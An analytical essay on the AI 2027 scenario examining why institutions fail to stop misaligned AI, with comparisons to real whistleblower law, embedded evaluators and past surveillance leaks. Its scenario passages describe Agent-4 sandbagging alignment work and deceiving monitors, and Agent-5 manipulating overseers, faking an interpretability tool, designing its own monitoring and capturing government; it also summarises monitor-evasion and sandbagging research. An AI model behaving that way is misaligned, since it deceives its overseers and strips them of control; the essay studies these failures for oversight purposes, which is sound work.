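# Why Congress, the courts, the press and oversight bodies fail to stop Agent-5 in AI 2027

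## What does the race ending say about each institution?

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. It runs from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. In the race ending, development continues after a warning, and an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the people in charge retreat to a safer design and most of humanity does well. The main actor is OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Agent-5, OpenBrain's last AI system in the race ending, becomes the US government's trusted adviser while it works to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4.

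The race ending takes place in a country with a Congress, courts, newspapers and many officials whose job is to prevent disasters. Each is a possible check, meaning a person or body outside the chain of command that can find out about a decision, delay it or stop it. None of them stops Agent-5. AI 2027 explains some of these failures in detail and covers others in a single line.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. Eli Lifland ranks first in RAND's forecasting program, according to the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen worked on every part of the story, Romeo Dean did the computing and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote a few drafts to make them more engaging, Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026),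 an interview on an AI risk podcast. The story has reached some of the institutions it depicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

### How much weight the details bear

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they discarded the draft and started over many times. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then returned to the branching point and wrote the other ending. They recommend neither ending as a plan, though they think choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race.

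AI 2027 is deliberately far more specific than anyone's knowledge of the future could justify. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the big questions, including government involvement and misalignment (an AI's having goals other than those its developers tried to train in). The team then filled in details that it knew to be individually improbable. The White House's close involvement with the leading company is therefore a considered prediction. The type of defense contract that ties them together is a placeholder, and AI 2027 says in a note that the team has little confidence in it. Absences are harder to interpret. The race ending may include no judges because the team predicts that they will do nothing, or because the story already had enough characters.

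Kokotajlo and colleagues also regard their forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. By October 2027, when Congress and the press enter the story, they liken their task to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. That difficulty concerns the AI's strategy, whereas predicting how a congressional committee will use a subpoena is a more ordinary forecasting problem, with a long record to draw on.

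In its latest statement, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Its timelines were slightly shorter than those in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was mid-2028, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. These dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, so they are not evidence of whether an institution would step in.

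The AI Futures Project also conceded that one of its predictions was wrong. In the story, Beijing pools China's AI projects behind DeepCent in mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened. This matters to the plot because fear of DeepCent drives much of what follows.

### The silo, and the months before the leak

The events involving the institutions begin in January 2027, so as of December 2026 they are all still predictions. By then OpenBrain has a system called Agent-2, which it keeps in-house. AI 2027 limits knowledge of the system's full abilities to a "silo", a small group of company staff and officials counted in a footnote. OpenBrain supplies 200 people: 140 who work on making the AI more capable, 25 in security, monitoring and control, 15 on teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities, 10 executives, and 10 alignment researchers, whose job is to give the AI the goals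 its developers intend. The government supplies 50, all from the executive branch: 15 from the White House, 5 from the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and 10 each from the Department of Defense (DOD), the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The footnote also includes several Chinese spies. It lists no legislators, judges or inspectors general.

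In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the DOD and AISI. The company wants the goodwill of the executive branch because, as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it, that branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Their note 28 takes up the obvious objection: why can't Congress stop them, and what about the courts? The answer fits on one line: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." (POTUS is the President.)

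This is the only direct explanation in AI 2027 of why neither body acts. AI 2027 doesn't match the reasons to the bodies, so a reader has to guess whether, for example, the courts fail to act because they are slow or because they are deferential. The rest of the note lists what else OpenBrain stands to gain from a friendly White House, such as less red tape, help with security and the preemption of state legislation. State governments, which might have been another check, get no further attention.

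Later in February, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, which gives everyone in Washington a reason to hurry. Over the following months, several lesser checks fail. A DOD contract brings in security clearances in May, and some AI safety sympathizers lose their roles or their jobs for fear that they might blow the whistle. The British government's AI institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as external release, so the institute sees nothing. In July the trailing American companies lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because the President already supports it. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of the next model, one week before its public release. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous, above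 all for designing bioweapons, but the release goes ahead.

In August the President wonders whether the AIs are on his side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. His officials agree with the company on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters, but nobody uses it in the race ending. The officials also wiretap OpenBrain's employees to find the last Chinese spy. Wiretaps ordinarily require a judge's order, but AI 2027 mentions no judge.

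### The memo, the leak and the vote

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It does AI research better than any human, it runs in 300,000 copies, and it is misaligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues have an older system, Agent-3, catch it. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, which is odd unless they had been using part of their ability to do those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up a good deal of thinking about deception and AI takeover. The human alignment researchers set out the case in an internal memo and urge the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 while they find out what is going on. The leadership listens. But the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity. (The company's board of directors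 appears only in a comparison: OpenBrain's staff can follow their AIs about as well as the board can follow OpenBrain.)

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Lifland, retelling the story on AXRP, says this person has quit the company, a detail missing from the scenario. The public learns of Agent-4 for the first time, along with test results on its skill at persuasion and bioweapons. The backlash is huge, and 20 percent of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. AI 2027 describes no later action by Congress against the company in the race ending, nor what became of the subpoenas.

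The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of several government employees and company leaders. It then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that oversight is now in place. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The story does not identify the committee's members, but the AI Futures Project's online summary describes the deciders as OpenBrain and senior DOD officials, who would lose a lot of power by slowing down. The worried researchers put their case to the committee. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and China is close behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

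The slowdown ending follows from the same meeting with the tally reversed, so the endings differ by the votes of two of the ten members. AI 2027 attributes the reversed result to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. By that account, the newspaper story comes within two votes of working in the race ending. Congress has less to do with the outcome. Its one concrete act in the slowdown ending, shortly after the vote, is to pass a few payments for displaced workers.

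### After Agent-5

After the vote, Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, which it delivers in November. OpenBrain deploys the new system internally after some debate. With access to the company's email and chat messages, Agent-5 plays office politics better than any group of humans. It manipulates the Oversight Committee by keeping alarming evidence from the members and quickly supplying polished, reassuring evidence, including a fake instrument for reading an AI's thoughts. The instrument gives correct answers in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. AI 2027 describes the committee as easy to persuade because it had decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, although the vote was only in October. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy and keeps the monitoring system, most of which Agent-5 designed. Meanwhile, China offers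 large concessions in return for a pause, the American public mostly favors talks, and the President sides with the company.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and the few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Within a few months it will be a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The methods AI 2027 gives it are fairly ordinary. It slants its advice and arranges favors, for instance by telling one official what a certain senator wants. It might also use blackmail, but only when it is extremely sure of not getting caught. People in government, media, the military and business can also choose from a range of lesser products that Agent-5 has designed. According to AI 2027, December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible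 chance of keeping control.

By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and the monitoring no longer works at all. AI safety advocates are ridiculed because the disasters they predicted did not come, and some of those still suspicious of Agent-5 soften after long conversations with it. AI 2027 does not refer to "total capture of government and media" until early 2030. By then, a joint successor to Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart gets the permission it wants to build on land where people live. AI 2027 never explains how an AI captured the media. The closest it comes to giving a mechanism is the range of products it describes for December 2027.

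Agent-5's persuasive powers matter less to this plot than one might expect. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix on the subject that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist. The AI Futures Project similarly writes in its summary that getting the AI deployed is not very difficult, because the humans wanted to deploy it anyway.

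### Congress, courts and press in the rest of the document

The race ending contains little about Congress, the courts or the press. In Appendix R, on people who use AI to take over a country, Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss faked elections, constitutional crises and AIs trained to obey the law, but give none of the three a role. In Appendix V, on who rules after the slowdown ending, Oversight Committee members who object to a colleague's plot could go to the press or to Congress, and Congress would likely demand democratic control of the AIs. Congress could have real influence if the committee were split, but it could do little against a united front of AIs across government, industry and the military.

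The slowdown ending also has a presidential candidate who wants the AI under congressional control. His opponent, the Vice President, replies that Congress would be too slow, which is the first reason in note 28. The 2028 election takes up several months of this ending. The committee gives both parties equal use of its AI, partly because it expects that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly otherwise. The race ending doesn't mention the election.

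Kokotajlo and colleagues think a lawsuit can delay a government in a hurry, yet nobody in the story sues OpenBrain. In August 2027 the White House considers taking datacenters from OpenBrain's competitors, and AI 2027 notes that if the competitors' chief executives resisted, the result would be a political and legal nightmare. When the government does take over the competitors' projects in the slowdown ending, the plan works because those executives agree not to sue.

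### Three kinds of failure

In the race ending, checks fail in three ways. A check is *kept uninformed* when it lacks the facts, *overruled* when it has the facts but loses the decision, and *made dependent* when it comes to rely on the AI it should judge. A body can move from one to another, as Congress does between September and December 2027. Two of the five bodies in the table are checks only in a loose sense, since the safety staff work for OpenBrain and the Oversight Committee includes OpenBrain's leaders. They are included because both had a real chance to stop the project.

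| Check | Date | What happens in the story | What the authors leave out | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | September–October 2027 | They write the memo, ask the company to shelve Agent-4, brief the committee and lose | What happens to the whistleblower; whether anyone refuses to go on working | Overruled |
| Press | October 2027; early 2030 | The New York Times reports the memo and the public turns on OpenBrain; by 2030 the AI controls the media | Any reporting after October; how the capture came about | Kept uninformed until the leak, then overruled, later made dependent |
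| Congress | October and December 2027 | It issues subpoenas; two months later its most powerful members consult Agent-5 | Whether anyone testifies or hands over documents; any bill or budget vote to restrain OpenBrain | Kept uninformed until the leak, later made dependent |
| Oversight Committee | October–November 2027 | It hears both sides, votes 6–4 for Agent-4, then widens Agent-5's autonomy | Who the members are; how the company and government sides voted | Four members overruled in October; the whole committee made dependent in November |
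| Courts | February 2027 (note 28 only) | Nothing | Any lawsuit, injunction or warrant | Kept uninformed |

The assignments are partly a matter of judgment. For the courts, the only evidence is the phrase "out of the loop", and a judge can't do much without a petition, even with perfect information. Congress in October is also hard to place. After the leak it knows roughly what the newspaper's readers know, but AI 2027 doesn't follow up on the subpoenas, so we can't tell whether Congress ever learned more. The AI Futures Project emphasizes secrecy. One lesson it draws from the scenario is that the public will probably be months behind the best AI, which leaves "little oversight" over the decisions of a few executives and officials.

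All five institutions have failed to stop the project by the end of October 2027, before Agent-5 exists. Once built, Agent-5 keeps the committee content and turns legislators and officials into clients. Agent-4 does exist in October, but AI 2027 never shows it lobbying a legislator, a reporter or a committee member. It influences the vote indirectly, by deliberately doing poor work on the alignment research that might have exposed it. This is partly why the researchers had only circumstantial evidence to bring to the committee.

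## Why do the company's safety staff fail to stop the AI?

OpenBrain's alignment researchers have evidence against Agent-4 by September 2027, two months before Agent-5 exists. They take it directly to the people in charge, but they fail to stop the AI. The reasons go back to the spring, and only some depend on how capable Agent-4 is.

### From the clearances to the pile of memos

In April 2027 the safety team is trying to align Agent-3. The model fabricates data less often as its honesty training continues, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. In AI 2027, the company's general attitude is that the techniques seem to work in practice, and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying". The evidence in the story is nearly always inconclusive, so the safety staff can rarely meet that burden.

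In May, OpenBrain's defense contract requires everyone who works on its models to hold a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but the resulting purge removes AI safety sympathizers who might become whistleblowers, along with some non-Americans and people with suspect political views. Their loss hardly affects OpenBrain because AIs now do so much of the work. Some trailing companies adopt similar measures, so dismissed researchers may struggle to find the same work elsewhere.

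AI 2027 doesn't say how many of the ten alignment researchers in the silo are removed in the purge. Losing even a few would matter, because the purge targets the people most inclined to take weak evidence of misalignment seriously. Those who remain have fewer allies in September and know what happens to people suspected of talking. The purge doesn't prevent leaks, since somebody gives the misalignment memo to the New York Times in October.

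After the staff lose their argument before the Oversight Committee, management makes quick fixes by changing the Spec (the document that sets out how the AI should behave) and doing a little retraining. This removes the warning signs but not their cause. Then the weaker AIs that monitor Agent-4 flag some of its statements as lies. When the humans ask about its research, Agent-4 pretends the work is beyond human understanding and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The researchers write more urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring a "giant pile" of them.

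If anything, the story overstates the staff's ability to catch Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they find it very plausible that nobody would catch it.

### Why the evidence persuades specialists and not managers

The memo rests on two main findings, and each could have an innocent explanation. The first is that random noise, which normally makes a neural network perform worse, improves Agent-4's scores on some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 is deliberately underperforming, but AI developers often see a small change improve results for no known reason, and AI 2027 compares the anomaly to prompts that mysteriously work better than others.

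The second finding is that probes of Agent-4's internal activity pick up signs of thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Some of these are to be expected, because part of Agent-4's job is alignment research. They also appear during unrelated work, which is more worrying, but a skeptical manager can always reply that the probes are misfiring.

Real detection methods can also give wrong results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably pick those out. A little extra training on a correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. A rising score is roughly what OpenBrain's researchers see in Agent-4.

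Evidence like this moves people by different amounts depending on how likely they already thought scheming was. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of the two findings is four times as likely if Agent-4 is scheming as if it isn't, and that the findings are independent. Together they multiply the odds of scheming by 16. A specialist who started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, ends at odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A manager who started at 1 percent and reasons just as well ends at odds of 16 to 99, or about 14 percent. If both findings come from a single quirk of the network, the second adds no evidence, and the specialist ends at 50 percent and the manager at about 4 percent.

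A 14 percent chance that the AI running the company's cybersecurity is scheming justifies a pause if trusting a scheming AI would be more than about six times as bad as pausing for nothing. Most people would think an AI takeover is easily that much worse. But OpenBrain's leaders believe a pause could give China the lead and, with it, control over the future, so the two mistakes look about equally bad to them. The managers could therefore accept everything the specialists told them about the probes and still refuse to pause.

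Specialists can be unsure too. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had shown METR a great deal of internal data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. AI's effect on research speed is probably easier to measure than whether a model is scheming, because the model has no obvious motive to hide that effect.

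### What happened to OpenAI's safety staff

Parts of the history of OpenAI, where Kokotajlo once worked, resemble the scenario. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback. A month later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

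That same month Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused, including Kokotajlo, stood to lose equity they had already earned. After Piper's report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. None of the people who left in 2024 said that a model was working against the company, so the episode is evidence of how OpenAI treated dissent, but little evidence of how it would treat a memo like the one in the story. It also gave Kokotajlo first-hand knowledge of how an AI company treats dissent, though it may also lead him to generalize from one company.

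A closer parallel to the purge came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked.

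OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge who is right, but the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on that. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that current employees were afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

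### What the law protects

OpenAI's written rules allow some disclosures and forbid others. Employees may report to government agencies, OpenAI states in its background to the policy on raising concerns, and since April 2024 they have had an anonymous line inside the company. In the policy itself OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. Using the internal line may feel safer than it is. According to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises insiders at AI companies, people who had reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. (This doesn't prove that internal reporting is the riskier choice. If nearly everyone tries the company first, nearly all the cases will involve people who did.)

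California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and would protect some of OpenBrain's researchers. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The researchers who wrote the memo would qualify, but a worried engineer on a product team might not. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

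SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Agent-4's behavior is close to one kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenBrain's lawyers would presumably argue, as the managers do, that the evidence is only circumstantial.

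The act has several gaps when applied to the events in the story. It doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and OpenBrain has such a contract with the Defense Department. It also offers little to the people who lose their jobs in May, because they haven't yet disclosed anything. California's general whistleblower statute protects them better, since it also covers an employer who retaliates in the belief that someone *may* report a violation of the law to an agency. But an employee dismissed because the government refused a clearance has a weak case. Courts have been very reluctant to second-guess such refusals since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988.

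A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and let them report to Congress. It would cover reports of breaches of federal law and of any failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The memo's complaint fits the second category well. The Senate sent the bill to committee. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

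If a report contains classified information, fewer people can lawfully hear it. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill gives anyone a right to share such information with a person who lacks clearance, which probably rules out the California attorney general. A separate federal law protects employees of defense contractors who report to members of Congress or inspectors general, but it creates no new right to disclose classified material. This law may not apply to OpenBrain's employees, because the company's agreement is of a flexible type that falls outside ordinary procurement rules. A cleared researcher would be safest reporting to an inspector general or to a congressional committee whose members and staff can handle classified information. AI 2027 never says whether the memo is classified. If it is, the whistleblower who gives it to the New York Times has none of these protections and risks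 prosecution under the Espionage Act.

### A release that OpenAI did stop

OpenAI's managers did hold back a model in 2026 because of its alignment. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In AI 2027, managers make a comparable decision only in the slowdown ending, while in the race ending they always find a reason to continue when they see a warning.

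The decision is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI gave up a release, whereas OpenBrain's researchers want the company to stop using Agent-4 internally, which would slow its research. OpenAI also lost little, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, and nobody there had reason to think that a few weeks' delay would give China control over the future.

The type of evidence probably mattered as well. GPT-6.1 failed tests against a standard the company already had, so the model's defenders had to explain the failure. In the scenario, Agent-4 passes its tests, and the researchers have to persuade managers that it passes them dishonestly. If Agent-4's developer had agreed in advance which results would make it stop, the burden of proof would not have fallen on the naysayers, at least for the dangers the company had thought to test for.

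### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have also worked at Anthropic since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

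Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's publications of November 5, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator working inside Anthropic had therefore disagreed with the company in public, although on a point where both thought the immediate danger was small.

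OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but argued that it falls well short of that promise. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

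The other two have published their terms in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, as Agent-4 does when it builds Agent-5. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concerns the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

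| Arrangement | Size or length | What the evaluator can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Its conclusions, the fact of any redaction, and whether its findings depended on the missing material | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, including an account of how redactions affect the conclusions | Confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavorable; anything learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
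| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | One report, including which requests for access OpenAI refused | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

The restrictions on talking to employees may do the most harm. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. For people like the OpenBrain employees who wrote the memo, an outsider who must first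 notify management isn't much of an alternative to a reporter.

Gyges (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR is also short of staff, and some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison fails on this point because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's public disagreement in November suggests that Gyges underrates its independence of mind, but he is right about its authority.

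Six such people inside OpenBrain in September 2027 would probably see the memo within days. Under Anthropic's terms, they could then publish the conclusion that Agent-4 may be working against the company, even if every supporting graph stayed secret, and so lawfully do part of the whistleblower's job. But they would first have to keep their places through May. The clearance rule covers anyone who works on OpenBrain's models and forces out AI safety sympathizers, which evaluators from a safety nonprofit are almost by definition.

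### The meaning of "deployment"

The scenario's British institute sees nothing because OpenBrain counts a model as deployed only when it goes to outside customers. Agent-2 and Agent-3 do their most important work inside the company. In August the closest allies get limited access to some copies of Agent-3, to win goodwill in case of a conflict. When the memo leaks in October, foreign governments realize they have been seeing obsolete models.

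This is one of the more realistic details in AI 2027. SB 53 similarly defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which excludes the developer's own use. It partly makes up for this by separately requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so about twelve years' worth could happen between summaries.

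*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues against waiting until release to test a model, because some of the worst risks arise during internal use, for instance if a model tampers with its successor. It adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. OpenAI's program partly addresses this problem, because its assessors can examine unreleased models. But under Transluce's terms, it can study a model that is only used internally and can't publish what it finds. If that model were Agent-4, the public would hear nothing from Transluce. The full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which at least has a right to see them, whereas OpenBrain's board plays no part in AI 2027.

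### Would the staff still have evidence to show?

At present, the most persuasive evidence about a model is often its own written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a manager with no technical training can read a passage in which a model plans to deceive someone. OpenBrain gives up this evidence in March 2027, when Agent-3 starts to think in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that humans can't read. From then on, the researchers have to rely on methods such as probing the model's internal activity and adding noise to it.

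Real developers may lose much of the same evidence more gradually. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one experiment, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments). Recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older models did. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment shows what they can do but not whether they would try it unprompted. The institute judges that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

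The staff of a real OpenBrain would therefore probably have some evidence to show in 2027, but less of it would be in plain English. A probe's reading does little to persuade a manager who doesn't trust the person who built the probe, and OpenBrain's managers already discount its naysayers. The researchers' best chance of convincing them may come earlier, while the model still writes down its thinking.

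## Why does the newspaper story not stop the AI?

OpenBrain's researchers can't persuade their managers, but the public, foreign governments and the White House all react within weeks of the researchers' memo reaching the New York Times. The press comes closest of any institution in AI 2027 to doing its job, but OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

### What the article changes

The headline is "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Most readers are easily convinced because they already distrust the company. OpenBrain's net approval was minus 35 percent in July, when much of the public saw AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, add to the backlash. In a note to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues say AI tops Gallup's list of the country's most important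 problems for the first time.

European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can) and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them. AI 2027 doesn't mention any sanction or trade measure that would pressure the United States into agreeing.

The White House can act, and it uses the article as a public reason to tighten its control of OpenBrain through the Oversight Committee. Officials were nervous before the memo leaked, because progress kept surprising them and they thought OpenBrain was becoming too powerful. By announcing that OpenBrain *had been* out of control, they admit that the headline was right but present the problem as solved. A reporter who wants to pursue the story now has to show that the new oversight is failing, which is harder than showing that there was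 none.

The article and the public's anger appear in both endings, so they may explain why the committee's vote is close, but not why the outcome differs. The public also disagrees about what should happen. Even after the vote to slow down, some people want AI shut down, others want to race faster, and activists talk about a basic income and open-source models. The researchers specifically demand that Agent-4 be shelved, but they do so in private, and AI 2027 describes no public campaign for it.

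### How long earlier leaks took to change the law

The closest precedents are two leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The first took about twenty months to reach print. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department whistleblower, contacted the New York Times reporter Eric Lichtblau in the spring of 2004, according to HuffPost. Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen learned that the NSA was eavesdropping without warrants on people in the United States, up to 500 at any given time. Shortly before that year's presidential election, senior officials persuaded the paper's editors not to run the story. NPR's *'Times' Held Story on U.S. Surveillance for a Year* (2005) explains that the government had argued that publication could harm its counterterrorism work, and that the editors took the objection seriously. They published the story on December 16, 2005,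 when Risen was about to break the news in a book, according to The Irish Times' *Furore over paper's decision to withhold report on US eavesdropping*.

AI 2027 includes no such delay, since the Times publishes the memo in the same month it gets it. But the White House could make a strong case for one, because the article describes a model with alarming bioweapons skills and would reveal something about OpenBrain's progress to China. Since the Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers ruling of 1971, the government has had little hope of blocking such an article in court, so it would have to persuade the editors, as it did in 2004. Even a two-month delay would push publication to December, when Agent-5 is already advising senior officials. A leaker can reduce this risk by going to several outlets. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor behind the second leak, did so in 2013, and he gave the Times' earlier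 delay as a reason for taking his documents elsewhere.

After the Times published the wiretapping story, the law changed slowly and mostly in the government's favor. In January 2007 the Bush administration placed the program under the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a lasting one in July 2008, 31 months after publication. The two laws authorized much of what the Times had exposed, and the second also shielded cooperating phone companies from lawsuits. According to a timeline by EFF, a digital rights group, a phone company that had been voluntarily giving the government its customers' call records in bulk asked after the article appeared to do so under court orders instead. The secret court issued the orders in May 2006, and the collection continued.

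The first program that Snowden's documents exposed, on June 5, 2013, was the NSA's bulk collection of call records. President Obama restricted searches of the records early in 2014. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015, almost two years after the first article, and the bulk collection stopped that November. Congress also had a deadline, because the provision the government relied on had expired the day before, and the program would have lost its legal basis if legislators had done nothing.

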